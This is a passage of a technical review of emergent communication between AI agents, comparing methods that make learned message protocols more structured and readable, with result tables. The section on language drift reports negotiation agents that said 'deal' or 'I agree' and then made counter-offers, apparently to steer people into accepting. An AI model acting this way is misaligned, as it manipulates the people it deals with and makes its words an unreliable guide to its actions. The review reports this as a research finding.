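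Abrupt replacement produced the most structure, although Li and Bowling had expected a gradually changing group of receivers to work better. Their explanation involves a bonus in the training objective that encourages the sender to vary its messages. When a new receiver can only guess, the sender's existing code brings little reward, so the bonus has more influence and the sender tries other codes, some of which are easier for the new receiver to learn. With ten receivers and one newcomer, the other nine still respond correctly to the old code, so there is little pressure on the sender to change it. When the researchers halved the bonus, replacing receivers no longer made a visible difference, so this setting is the first thing to check if resets don't help.

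In one of the better runs with replacement, the first symbol gave the colour and the second gave the shape, except for the yellow circle. A dictionary of 12 entries and one exception would cover all 32 objects. The most structured code from the runs without replacement used the same message for green and pink triangles.

Those examples were unusually good, however, and the average gain from 0.51 to 0.59 is modest. Part of the difference arose because codes became less structured and harder to teach when the same pair kept training. Without receiver replacement, it is better to stop training soon after the agents have solved the task.

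Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, found a larger benefit in the question-and-answer game of Kottur and colleagues. They trained five questioners and five answerers in random pairs and replaced one of each every 25,000 passes through the data. They tested the agents on objects with pairs of values held out of training, such as green and dotted. Accuracy on these objects rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. Comparison groups without replacement trained for just as long, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

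The choice of which agents to replace (the oldest, the least accurate or random ones) made no consistent difference. This gradual replacement may have worked because it was more disruptive than Li and Bowling's. With one newcomer among five agents on each side, 36% of random pairs include at least one newcomer, whereas in Li and Bowling's setup one receiver in ten is new.

Kottur and colleagues had combined two restrictions, a four-symbol answer vocabulary and a wiped memory. Cogswell and colleagues also tested these separately and found that wiping the memory made no difference for single pairs of agents. This suggests that the small vocabulary mattered more, at least on this harder test.

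### Copying the result instead of the message

In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, agents play a reconstruction game with two sets of synthetic images, one of simple scenes with coloured shapes and one of a robot arm. A new sender can use any message that leads the old receiver to the same final picture as the old sender's message, whereas in ordinary iterated learning it has to reproduce the message itself. Since several messages may produce that picture, the new sender has more freedom to find a simpler code.

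| Training | Scenes: topographic similarity | Scenes: error | Robot arm: topographic similarity | Robot arm: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No iterated learning | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.133 | 0.015 |
| Copying messages | 0.257 | 0.200 | 0.135 | 0.016 |
| Copying the final picture | 0.283 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.020 |

Copying the picture improved both structure and reconstruction for the scenes. For the robot arm, it improved structure slightly but raised the error by a third, which is hard to call a minimal loss. All the structure scores remained low.

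A decoding test gives more direct evidence of interpretability. The researchers trained a small network to predict properties such as shape from the messages. On categorical properties of the scenes, the network was 45% accurate with messages from the complete method, which also makes the receiver guess after every symbol and rewards the sender for varied messages. It was 34% accurate with messages from an earlier emergent-language method. For the robot arm, the two methods scored 54% and 53%. Decoding from continuous representations was 70% to 72% accurate for the scenes and 58% for the robot arm, so the messages were still harder to decode than the vectors they might replace. The method is worth trying for images, but it should have to pass a decoding test on those images.

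*Emergence of Recursive Language through Bootstrapping and Iterated Learning* (Kumar and Joseph, 2025) studied whether newcomers can learn a code in which one message contains another. A sender guided a receiver around a graph with six points, and directions for a two-step route combined the messages for each step. Two newcomers joined after 5,000 and 10,000 dialogues, at first only as receivers. Success fell sharply each time and then recovered, and by about 12,000 dialogues the newcomers used almost the same vocabulary as the original agents.

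The original agents stayed, so newcomers could keep learning from them. The experiment had no comparison group without newcomers and no structure scores. Its design also supplied the concepts of direction, distance and colour in advance. The experiment is evidence that a small recursive code can survive the arrival of new agents, but not that their arrival makes a code recursive or easier to read.

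### Larger groups and different kinds of agents

Training with many partners can also discourage codes that only one pair understands. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), agents communicated by sketching. As groups grew, their sketches looked more like the objects and became easier for agents from other groups to interpret. Giving only one side many partners did not fully prevent co-adaptation, so both senders and receivers should vary if strangers must understand the messages.

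A group also needs shared conventions if one dictionary is to work for all its members. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) tested how imitation affects this in a game with celebrity portraits:

| Agents | Imitation level | Success | Shared conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends and receives | 0 | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Each sends and receives | 0.2 | 97.4% | 82.7% |
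| Each sends and receives | 1 | 89.3% | 87.3% |
| Separate senders and receivers | 0 | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Separate senders and receivers | 0.2 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| Separate senders and receivers | 1 | 76.6% | 33.8% |

A little imitation is worthwhile for agents that both send and receive, since it raised agreement by 14 points and lowered success by only about one. Moving to full imitation added fewer than five points of agreement and lowered success by another eight. Agreement was far higher among agents with both roles than among separate senders and receivers, even when the latter were trained with imitation. Higher agreement leaves an analyst with fewer separate codes to interpret, though it doesn't make those codes compositional.

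Mixing different kinds of agents is riskier. In *Disentangling Categorization in Multi-agent Emergent Communication*, Garcia, Clouse and Butler (2022) combined three kinds of agents that processed photographs differently. The first used a standard vision network, the second compared pictures with stored examples of typical parts, and the third had internal dimensions aligned with known categories. They report that mismatched agents can develop more compositional codes, but the mismatch can cut accuracy by up to 40%.

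The scores support only a weak version of the claim about compositionality. Topographic similarity here depends on the sender's representation of the pictures, so the fairest comparison is between pairs with the same type of sender. Of the 12 mismatched combinations across two sets of photographs, five scored higher than the matched pair with the same sender and seven scored lower. Many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs, and each combination had only five runs.

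Some of the results for kinds of object that the agents had not seen in training were:

| Sender | Receiver | Topographic similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.25 | 76.6% |
| Standard | Typical parts | 0.32 | 74.9% |
| Typical parts | Typical parts | 0.40 | 67.5% |
| Typical parts | Known categories | 0.45 | 33.3% |

The last pair had the most structured code of all the combinations on these photographs, but half the accuracy of the matched pair with the same sender. Perhaps the sender encodes its own representation of the pictures very consistently, but the receiver lacks the distinctions needed to use the messages. The second pair had a higher structure score than the matched pair above it and lost less than two points of accuracy, but there was no way to predict which combination would achieve this. Mismatched agents are a poor first choice for making a protocol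 readable, though they make sense if the finished system has to connect different models anyway.

### Larger tasks and training budgets

Most of these gains come from small games and may not carry over to larger ones. In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues trained agents on photographs with more than 1,000 distractors. According to Bailey and colleagues, Chaabouni's group warns that methods which increase compositionality in toy problems may do nothing in more realistic settings, or even do harm. In the photograph games of Rita and colleagues, the benefit carried over only in part, as accuracy improved without a matching rise in measured structure.

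Unstable training was a large problem at this scale. Agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method reached 76% accuracy on new pictures, and a KL penalty raised this to over 98%. Such a penalty typically adds a term like

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,S_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

to the loss, which discourages the sender from moving far from an earlier version of itself in one step. VQ-VIB's KL penalty limits how much information a message carries, whereas this one limits how fast the code changes.

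Without the penalty, the baseline would be misleadingly weak. A readable code that reached 85% would score 9 points above the unstable agents but 13 points below the stable ones. Resets seem to work by getting the sender to change its code, and a strong penalty would limit that change. Relaxing the penalty for a while after each reset might help, but this needs testing.

The methods differ greatly in how much training they require:

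- **Weight decay, dropout and removing layer normalisation** add almost nothing to a single run, apart from the runs needed to tune them.
- **A new receiver after every sender update** takes about 50 to 250 receiver updates for each sender update.
- **Periodic replacement** took 300,000 updates in Li and Bowling's experiment, although 6,000 were enough to solve the task. That is 50 times as long for an average gain of 0.08 in topographic similarity.
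- **Larger groups** need training in proportion to their size. If $N$ agents each need $k$ interactions and every interaction involves two of them, the total is $Nk/2$. For 100 agents with 100,000 interactions each, that makes 5 million.

It makes sense to begin with weight decay and test the receiver without layer normalisation. If held-out accuracy is still far below training accuracy, the next step is to try new or periodically replaced receivers, starting with a small version of the task. A variant called seeded iterated learning is meant instead to keep a pretrained sender that already uses English from drifting away from it.

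The interval between replacements should be long enough for success to recover fully, and the last generation should finish training before anyone evaluates or deploys the system. A system evaluated just after a reset could appear to have lost nearly all ability to communicate. If success recovers less with each generation, the interval is probably too short or the agents are copying too little of the old code. If success recovers but structure stays the same, the sender may be exploring too little, or the new agents may be copying the old code too exactly. The comparison group without replacement should include both agents that stop training once they solve the task and agents trained for the full budget, because long training alone can make a code less structured.

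## Changing what the agents must talk about

Penalties, noise and new receivers can make a code more regular, but a regular code may still describe things that no person would mention. The task largely determines what the messages describe. Most studies that Bailey and colleagues list use referential games, where agents can win by describing any difference between the objects.

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated Lazaridou and colleagues' game with two photographs, such as a cat and a car. The agents received each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers from a vision network trained to recognise objects. After training the agents, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these lists with random numbers. The agents still picked the right list 95% of the time.

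This alone doesn't prove that the agents had ignored cats and cars, since a person could also tell two patterns of noise apart, for instance by saying which is darker. But the agents' internal representations also suggest that they had. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the vision network and -0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. On average, the representations of photographs of the same kind of object became less alike during training, although learning concepts should have made them more alike. The sender's and receiver's similarity scores for pairs of pictures still matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98.

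The sender in this game sees both pictures and can simply compare them. Hiding the distractors from the sender doesn't remove the problem. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can also win by turning the pixels into a hash code, which identifies a picture without describing it.

### Telling objects apart or rebuilding them

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, explain why referential games, which they call discrimination games, allow this. They call a protocol semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are, on average, closer together than inputs picked at random:

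$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid m)\big]<\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $m$ the message, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

In a reconstruction game with squared distance as the loss, the receiver's best answer to a message is the average of all inputs that produce that message. The expected loss then equals the left side of the inequality, so the best sender uses the same message for inputs that are close together.

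In a discrimination game, the best receiver rules out every candidate that would have produced a different message and guesses among the rest. With one distractor, the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

which is the chance that the target and a random distractor share a message. This depends on how often the sender uses each message, and not at all on which inputs share it. A sender that assigns inputs to messages at random, in equal numbers, can therefore be optimal.

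The eight objects in a row from the section on information penalties illustrate the difference. Suppose there are four words, and the sender uses the same word for 1 and 8, for 2 and 7, for 3 and 6, and for 4 and 5. Accuracy with a random distractor is 92.9%, the same as when neighbours share a word. But the average position for every word is 4.5, so a receiver that has to rebuild the position does no better than it would without a message. The variance within words is 5.25, equal to the variance of the whole row, so the code is not semantically consistent. When neighbours share a word, the variance within words is 0.25.

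The definition is very easy to satisfy. A code fails only if every message has the same average input. Even a code that uses one word for odd positions and another for even positions passes, with a variance of 5. The size of the reduction in variance is more informative than whether a code passes.

The proofs assume a receiver that can learn any function, a sender that can learn at least one consistent code, and discrimination candidates drawn independently. They also assume that distance between inputs reflects meaning. This is doubtful for raw pixels, since moving an object across a picture changes many pixels. Ben Zion and colleagues suggest using the output of a pretrained network instead.

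The loss must also give credit for near misses. If the receiver assigns a probability to every object and the loss depends only on the probability of the correct one, the best sender maximises the mutual information between inputs and messages, regardless of which inputs share a message. Some papers also call this a reconstruction game, so it helps to check which loss a paper uses.

In their experiments, Ben Zion and colleagues gave both kinds of agents the same test with 41 candidates. For agents trained on reconstruction, the choice was the candidate closest to the rebuilt picture:

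| Pictures and training task | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Variance within messages, against random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 31.6% | 0.34 | 48% lower |
| Shapes, discrimination | 62.0% | 0.09 | 18% lower |
| Digits, reconstruction | 88.0% | 0.37 | 64% lower |
| Digits, discrimination | 78.8% | 0.36 | 31% lower |

Reconstruction produced more consistent messages than discrimination for both sets of pictures. It halved accuracy on shapes but raised it on handwritten digits. On the digits, however, the discrimination agents used only about 400 different messages, compared with 2,500 for the reconstruction agents. In theory, they should have benefited from using as many messages as possible, so they were probably poorly trained, and the gain from reconstruction may be partly due to better training.

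Ben Zion and colleagues also prove that reconstruction can make inputs with similar messages closer to each other than random inputs are, provided the receiver's answer changes only gradually with the message and is better than a fixed guess. Discrimination gives no such guarantee. Their experiments on this point were inconclusive.

### Sets and concepts instead of single objects

A designer can keep the referential game but change what the sender refers to. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) compares three versions. In the first, the target is a single picture, say of a red triangle. In the set game, the targets are several different red triangles, and both agents see the same pictures. In the concept game, the sender and receiver see different red triangles, so describing the pixels of one picture is little use because the receiver never sees that picture.

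In the games with simple drawings, each round had ten targets and ten distractors. The receiver judged each picture separately, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On concepts not seen in training, accuracy was 98% in the single-object game, 87% in the set game and 75% in the concept game.

These figures don't measure the cost of a more readable code, because the three tests require different things. In the single-object game, any detail of the picture will do. In the concept game, the sender has to work out what ten pictures have in common, and the concept may be something like "blue or rectangle". A fair comparison tests all the agents on the same game:

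| Tested on | Trained on single objects | Trained on sets | Trained on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, single objects | 98% | 91% | 83% |
| Drawings, sets | 56% | 90% | 83% |
| Drawings, concepts | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| Birds, single objects | 91% | 85% | 82% |
| Birds, sets | 64% | 84% | 78% |
| Birds, concepts | 56% | 75% | 82% |

If the finished system only has to pick out single drawings, training on sets lowers performance by 7 points and training on concepts lowers it by 15. If agents that can't communicate do no better than guessing, these drops are 15% and 31% of the benefit of communicating. If the system has to handle categories, agents trained on single objects are nearly useless, although with drawings the researchers tested them only on combinations of one colour and one shape.

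The messages also became more structured. When all agents described single drawings, topographic similarity was 0.00 after training on single objects, 0.42 after sets and 0.63 after concepts. For birds, it was 0.04, 0.16 and 0.15. The sender in the concept game consistently described red triangles as "deeee", while the sender in the single-object game used many different messages for them.

For comparison, Mu and Goodman also trained receivers on the true definitions of the concepts, and these reached 99.8% accuracy with the drawings. The drawings were therefore clear enough, and the agents' lower scores came from their codes or from imperfect training. For birds, receivers given human captions reached 79% on familiar species. Mu and Goodman treat this as an upper bound, but agents in the concept game scored 88%, presumably because each caption described only one photograph.

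Mu and Goodman also tested whether the codes combined meanings systematically. They trained a network to turn the messages for "red" and "triangle" into one for "red and triangle", then used it to generate messages for new combinations. In the concept game, receivers were 70% accurate with these messages, 84% with the sender's own messages, and 56% with the sender's message for the most similar known concept. The code was therefore partly compositional, but not always in a way a person could follow. For example, one sender's message for green triangles reused symbols from its message for "green" but none from its message for "triangle".

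Agents trained on sets or concepts of drawings often got stuck at about 83% accuracy because they described colour and ignored shape. Mu and Goodman largely avoided this by making the sender choose a tenth of its symbols at random during training. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each attribute, since agents can average 83% while completely ignoring one.

### Different views of the same thing

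The concept game combines two changes, since it uses several targets and also shows the agents different pictures. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the second change alone. In one version of their game, the receiver saw a different cat and a different car from the sender:

| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
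| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Different views helped the agents communicate about kinds of object, but the agents still did very well on noise. Training also became much less reliable. Only 19 of 100 runs reached 80% success, compared with 96 when both agents saw the same photographs.

Mu and Goodman found that different views of a single target increased structure for birds but not for drawings. Adding more targets raised topographic similarity for both drawings and birds, in both the set game and the concept game, so it makes sense to add targets first. With drawings, agents trained on the set game did better in the concept game than agents trained on the concept game itself, although with birds they did worse.

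### When only some attributes matter

In an ordinary referential game, agents can't choose how general to be, as people do when they say "the red one" if colour is enough and "the small red circle" if it isn't. In *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, Ohmer and colleagues (2022) therefore let the target be a concept at any level of generality, and the receiver had to find an object that fit it. They conclude that communicating about hierarchies of concepts supports compositionality.

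This makes sense because there are more concepts to express but no more attribute values. Three attributes with four values each give 64 objects. If the sender may have to leave out one or two attributes, there are $5^3-1=124$ concepts. A compositional code can still express all of them with 12 symbols by omitting the symbols for irrelevant attributes, while a code with a separate message for each concept grows from 64 messages to 124.

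Even when some attributes are irrelevant to the task, the channel must be small enough to discourage arbitrary codes for whole objects, as Kottur and colleagues showed with their game.

### Several receivers with different interests

Different receivers may also need different parts of a message. Lee (2024), in *One-to-Many Communication and Compositionality in Emergent Communication*, had a sender describe objects with four attributes to several receivers at once. Broadcasting alone did not help. Topographic similarity rose when each receiver had to report only some of the attributes, and it was highest when each reported just one. New receivers also learned these codes faster, even when they had to report all four attributes. Presumably a receiver that reports only colour learns more easily when the symbol for red doesn't depend on the object's shape.

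Specialists have an easier job than receivers that must report everything, which could have explained the result. But when Lee gave those receivers larger networks, their codes did not become more structured.

Accuracy on training objects was 99% because training continued until it reached that level. Held-out accuracy also tended to rise. But with eight attributes, a group of eight specialists and one receiver that reported everything did worse on held-out objects than a group in which all nine reported everything, even though the specialist group's code was more structured. The gain in readability may also be small. With pictures of 3D shapes, Lee measured concept best matching, which pairs each symbol with at most one concept and counts how often the best such pairing is right. The score was 47% with single-attribute specialists and 45% without them.

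Lee's other change was to reward receivers only if everyone in their group was right. This helped most when receivers were replaced one at a time, which had worked less well than abrupt replacement in Li and Bowling's experiments. With two receivers, the results were:

| Replacement | Topographic similarity, separate / shared reward | Held-out accuracy, separate / shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.26 / 0.28 | 61% / 69% |
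| One at a time | 0.30 / 0.34 | 70% / 84% |
| Both at once | 0.35 / 0.35 | 82% / 85% |

In a game with photographs and 100 candidates, requiring all ten receivers to answer correctly raised accuracy on unfamiliar categories from 86.9% to 89.7%, but topographic similarity did not clearly change.

Specialists led to symbols that kept their meaning anywhere in the message, while shared rewards led to symbols whose meaning depended on their position. Combining the two changes tended to reduce structure slightly, so it makes sense for a designer to start with only one.

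### Composition through Decomposition

The most readable codes in this group come from a method that teaches agents individual concepts before asking them to combine any. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, call it Composition through Decomposition. The same three researchers had earlier proposed quantised messages. Training has two stages:

1. **Decompose.** The sender sees 20 pictures that share one concept, such as blue. It averages their representations, which weakens whatever differs between them, and sends the nearest vector from a learned codebook. The receiver has to find another blue object among 20 distractors.
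2. **Compose.** The sender sees 20 pictures that share a whole description, such as "blue triangle on the left at the top". It sends the codebook vectors closest to their average, one for each concept in the description. None of the descriptions used for testing appear in training.

Carmeli and colleagues tested this on five datasets. One consisted of lists of five attributes with ten values each, and another encoded the same lists as QR codes. The others were coloured shapes, pairs of handwritten digits, and photographs containing two or three kinds of object. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time:

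| Data | Accuracy, second stage only | Accuracy, first stage only | Accuracy, both | Concept match, second stage only | Concept match, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lists | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Digit pairs | 41% | 89% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | 63% | – | 65% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

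"Concept match" is the concept best matching score. A score of 1.00 means that every symbol stands for exactly one concept, so a dictionary of 50 entries covers all 100,000 attribute lists. Positional disentanglement was only 0.05 for these lists, but this does not indicate a problem, because the messages have no fixed order. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, which ignores order, was 0.98.

The jump from 25% to 100% accuracy overstates the benefit, because a codebook trained without the first stage is a weak baseline. Ordinary Gumbel-softmax agents reached 99% on the attribute lists, with a concept match of 0.23. The results for that dataset therefore show only that a perfectly readable code did not reduce accuracy. For shapes, the best alternative without the first stage reached only 41%, so the two-stage method improved both accuracy and readability.

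The QR codes show that agents can succeed without readable messages even when the data are built from simple concepts. Changing "ceramic" to "leather" in one description changed all five symbols of the message. Adjusted mutual information, one of Mu and Goodman's main measures, was still 0.96. It is higher when agents use the same message each time for the same description, even if messages for related descriptions have nothing in common.

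The first stage requires a lot of supervision. The agents never see labels, but someone has to select pictures that share a concept, which takes the same knowledge as labelling them. The researchers also set the vocabulary size to the number of concepts and the message length to the number of concepts in a description. The agents therefore learn to recognise concepts the designer chose rather than discovering their own. A designer with such labels could also train an ordinary classifier and name its outputs, which would be a useful baseline.

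Choosing the wrong vocabulary size did limited damage with the better version of the codebook. With 20 symbols for ten digits, first-stage accuracy stayed at 100%, but about a third of symbol uses were synonyms. A simpler codebook with 15 symbols used only four of them, and accuracy fell to 34%. Message length is harder to get right if descriptions vary, because the method requires the number of symbols in advance. It also can't repeat a symbol, so it has no proper way to describe the number 11.

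The second stage usually gives the sender 20 examples of the same description, which a deployed agent would rarely have. When the sender had only one picture, accuracy on shapes fell from 99% to 70% and the concept match fell from 1.00 to 0.88. With photographs, accuracy rose from 65% to 92%, but the concept match fell from 0.64 to 0.36. The agents probably went back to identifying the particular picture, much as Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents did.

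### Choosing a task

If distances between inputs are meaningful, as with positions or sensor readings, a reconstruction loss that gives credit for near misses is the simplest choice. If the inputs are images and someone can group them by concept, Composition through Decomposition is worth trying first. If the images can be grouped only by whole category, such as bird species, the set game is easier to set up. Specialist receivers suit systems where different users need different parts of the message, but they require attribute labels.

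The new game can be used only for training, as long as the evaluation uses the task the finished system will perform and includes agents trained directly on that task.

Messages may not describe anything a person would recognise if the agents are highly accurate on noise, or if their accuracy drops sharply when the receiver gets a different picture of the same thing. If accuracy rises during training while the concept match falls, the agents have probably found a shortcut. Adding examples to each round or showing the agents different views is then more likely to help than training for longer.

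## Tying messages to human language

Even when every symbol in a code stands for exactly one concept, people need a dictionary to read it. They wouldn't need one if agents used ordinary words with their usual meanings. Designers can encourage this by training agents on examples of what a person would say in the same situation, but the agents can learn to produce the right words without using them the way people do.

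### Naming pictures between rounds

In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture-naming experiment, the sender either played the game with two photographs or named the object in one, with equal probability at each training step. There were 100 labels, one for each symbol in the vocabulary. The same layers of the sender's network processed the pictures in both tasks, so names it learned in the naming task could carry over to the game. The agents reached full coordination after about 5,000 rounds.

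When the target was an object from the naming task, the sender used the right label 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. In the other 53%, it used a different word, but the receiver still nearly always picked the right picture.

The human test used 298 pairs of photographs from another collection, up to three for each symbol, and ten people judged each pair. The receiver had picked the right picture in all of them. Only 8% of the pairs had human-written descriptions containing any of the 100 words, so the sender had to use words beyond their usual meanings. It used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, which all ten people understood, and "fence" for a patch of land, which eight understood.

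People's overall success rate of 68% is encouraging for words used in situations so unlike those they were trained on, but the receiver did better with the symbols than people did with the words, presumably because it had learned the sender's habits during play. The naming task also trained only the sender, so the experiment doesn't show whether the receiver would have understood a person.

### How English drifts

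Agents that start out with English can lose it when they train for reward. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained the Facebook chatbots mentioned in the opening section to divide books, hats and balls between them. Each agent valued the items differently, and neither knew the other's values. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and then practised negotiating to earn points.

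When both agents kept learning during practice, they diverged from human language. In one widely reported exchange, an agent repeated "to me" over and over. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that the reward did not favour English, so saying a word five times could come to mean wanting five of something.

The published agents avoided most of this. During practice, one agent learned while its partner stayed fixed, and every four updates for reward were followed by one on human dialogues. The learning agent's average score against the fixed partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the agent reached a deal in 67% of negotiations instead of 77%. People tended to walk away from an agent that kept repeating the same demand, whereas the simulated partner gave in.

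Some agents also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation. These agents sometimes opened a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In human negotiations, such words usually come just before the end, so the agents may have used them to make their offers more likely to be accepted.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the grammar decays, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, a word changes its meaning. In functional drift, an agent's actions stop matching its words, as when it agrees to one trade and makes another. Checking the messages for fluency can detect structural drift but may miss the other two.

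### Supervision before and during play

In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared training agents on human-language examples before they played together with doing so afterwards. For a given number of examples, the receiver understood the target language best on new inputs when the agents learned from all the examples before play began.

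A small example shows why. Suppose there are four colours and four words, and the human examples cover only red and blue. Agents that learn these first can use the two remaining words for green and yellow. They may get them the wrong way round, but every colour has its own word and at least two are correct. Agents that play first may end up like this:

| Colour | Word after play | Word after learning red and blue |
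|---|---|---|
| Red | "green" | "red" |
| Blue | "yellow" | "blue" |
| Green | "red" | "red" |
| Yellow | "blue" | "blue" |

The examples correct two words but leave the other two unchanged, so "red" now means both red and green. Lowe and colleagues saw this happen in a game with ten values. In a larger game, they started from artificial languages with the same structure as the target language. Reaching 95% accuracy still took three times as many examples as when supervision came first.

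Supervision only at the start is not enough, however. In a game with photographs and English captions, agents that learned from captions and then only played did much worse than agents that kept alternating between the two. A round of play usually reduced the receiver's understanding of English, and the next round of supervision more than made up for it, so saving agents for evaluation just after a supervised round is sensible. The alternating agents also understood captions better than agents trained on captions alone, so play helped them learn English as well as the task.

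### Seeded iterated learning

Going back to human examples works only if there are enough of them and they suit the task. Seeded iterated learning needs them only at the beginning. It goes through these steps:

1. Copy the current sender and receiver, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Let the teachers play for reward for a limited time.
3. Train the student sender briefly to imitate the teacher's messages.
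4. Train the student receiver to understand the student sender.
5. Make new teachers from these students and repeat.

Unlike in ordinary iterated learning, each new agent starts with the previous student's weights instead of random ones, so it can already produce English. Brief imitation again filters out irregularities, in this case the teacher's new quirks. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

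Lu and colleagues tested the method in a translation game. The sender translated French captions into English, and the receiver translated the English into German. The quality of the German measures task performance, and the quality of the English measures drift. Both are BLEU scores, on which higher is better:

| Training | German | English | Right picture found from the English |
|---|---|---|---|
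| Before play | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Play, with the sender fixed | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Play only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Play plus human examples, low weight | 27.4 | 19.2 | 13.6% |
| Play plus human examples, medium weight | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Play plus human examples, high weight | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

Training through play alone halved the English score. Fixing the sender preserved the English, but the German score was 5 points lower than with play alone. Seeded iterated learning gave the best German score. Using human examples at medium weight came within a point of that score and did slightly better on the picture test, so this simpler method is the one to try first where suitable examples exist. The weight has to be tuned, because too little allows drift and too much limits task performance.

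In comparisons, 22 people preferred the English from every other method to the drifted English by a clear margin. The differences between seeded iterated learning, human examples and the original English were too small to be conclusive.

Rewarding the sender for probable English improved on play alone, but the English still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning. That method has to continue for as long as the agents train for reward. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway through and returned to ordinary play, the English score fell sharply while the German kept improving. The German score measures task performance, so the task score alone would not have revealed the drift.

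In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report that both methods have weaknesses in long runs. Training that mixes in human examples can collapse in its late stages, while seeded iterated learning makes agents worse at predicting human text. They combine the two methods to reduce both problems.

### LangGround: sentences from language-model agents

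Many tasks have no record of people talking while they do them. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, had GPT-4 agents play the tasks instead and used their messages as examples. The method, called LangGround, works like this:

1. Three GPT-4 agents play through a text version of the task. The researchers record what each agent observed, what it did and what it told the others.
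2. A text-embedding model turns every recorded message into a vector of 256 numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. New agents, which are small networks, train on the task and send each other vectors of the same size. When an agent's observation and action match a recorded case, an extra loss pulls its message towards the vector of the recorded sentence.
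4. To translate a message into English, software looks up the recorded sentence with the nearest vector.

The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\sum_{t,i}\big[1-\cos(c_t^i,\,e_t^i)\big]$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss, $c_t^i$ is agent $i$'s message at step $t$, and $e_t^i$ is the vector of the recorded sentence. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If $\lambda$ is too high, the agents don't learn the task properly, and if it is too low, their messages don't move towards English.

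In one task, three predators search a five-by-five grid for a stationary prey, and all three have to reach it. They can see either the neighbouring squares or only their own. In the other task, three agents search five rooms for bombs and defuse them by cutting coloured wires in the right order, but no agent has cutters for all the colours.

LangGround agents did about as well as the best alternatives in the predator games, and they finished the bomb task in fewer steps than agents trained for the same amount with any other method. The 2021 autoencoder method came closest to LangGround in the predator games. Its agents learn messages that can be used to reconstruct their observations, but the messages aren't tied to English. The cosine similarity between LangGround agents' messages and the GPT-4 sentences was about 0.8 higher than for agents trained without the language loss.

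High similarity doesn't guarantee a correct translation. In one test, the researchers removed some prey locations from training and then had the agents report them. When the prey was at (1,1), the similarity was 0.81, but the example translation placed it at (1,0). The language examples also have to cover most situations. On a larger grid, similarity in situations without examples fell from 0.67 when three-quarters of situations had examples to 0.30 when half did and 0.19 when a quarter did.

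Li and colleagues also replaced one of the three agents with a GPT-4 agent that had not trained with the others. It received the nearest recorded sentence in place of each vector. These are the average numbers of steps to finish, so lower is better:

| Team | Predators that see neighbouring squares | Predators that see only their own | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
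| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two LangGround agents and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two autoencoder agents and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two silent agents and GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

In the bomb task, the new teammate, GPT-4, received the autoencoder agents' messages as more or less random sentences, yet those agents did better with it than the LangGround agents did. Each team played only 24 episodes and results varied widely between episodes, so none of the differences between these two methods is reliable. The advantage over silent agents in the bomb task is larger, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 understood the messages, because the two trained agents could still talk to each other. A better comparison would use the same LangGround agents but give GPT-4 sentences from other episodes.

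### Agents that speak in words

Toquebiau and colleagues make the words themselves the message. A set of hand-written rules describes what an agent sees in a tiny language of 6 to 11 words, for example "Prey North East". While the agents learn the task, they also learn to produce these descriptions, using the loss

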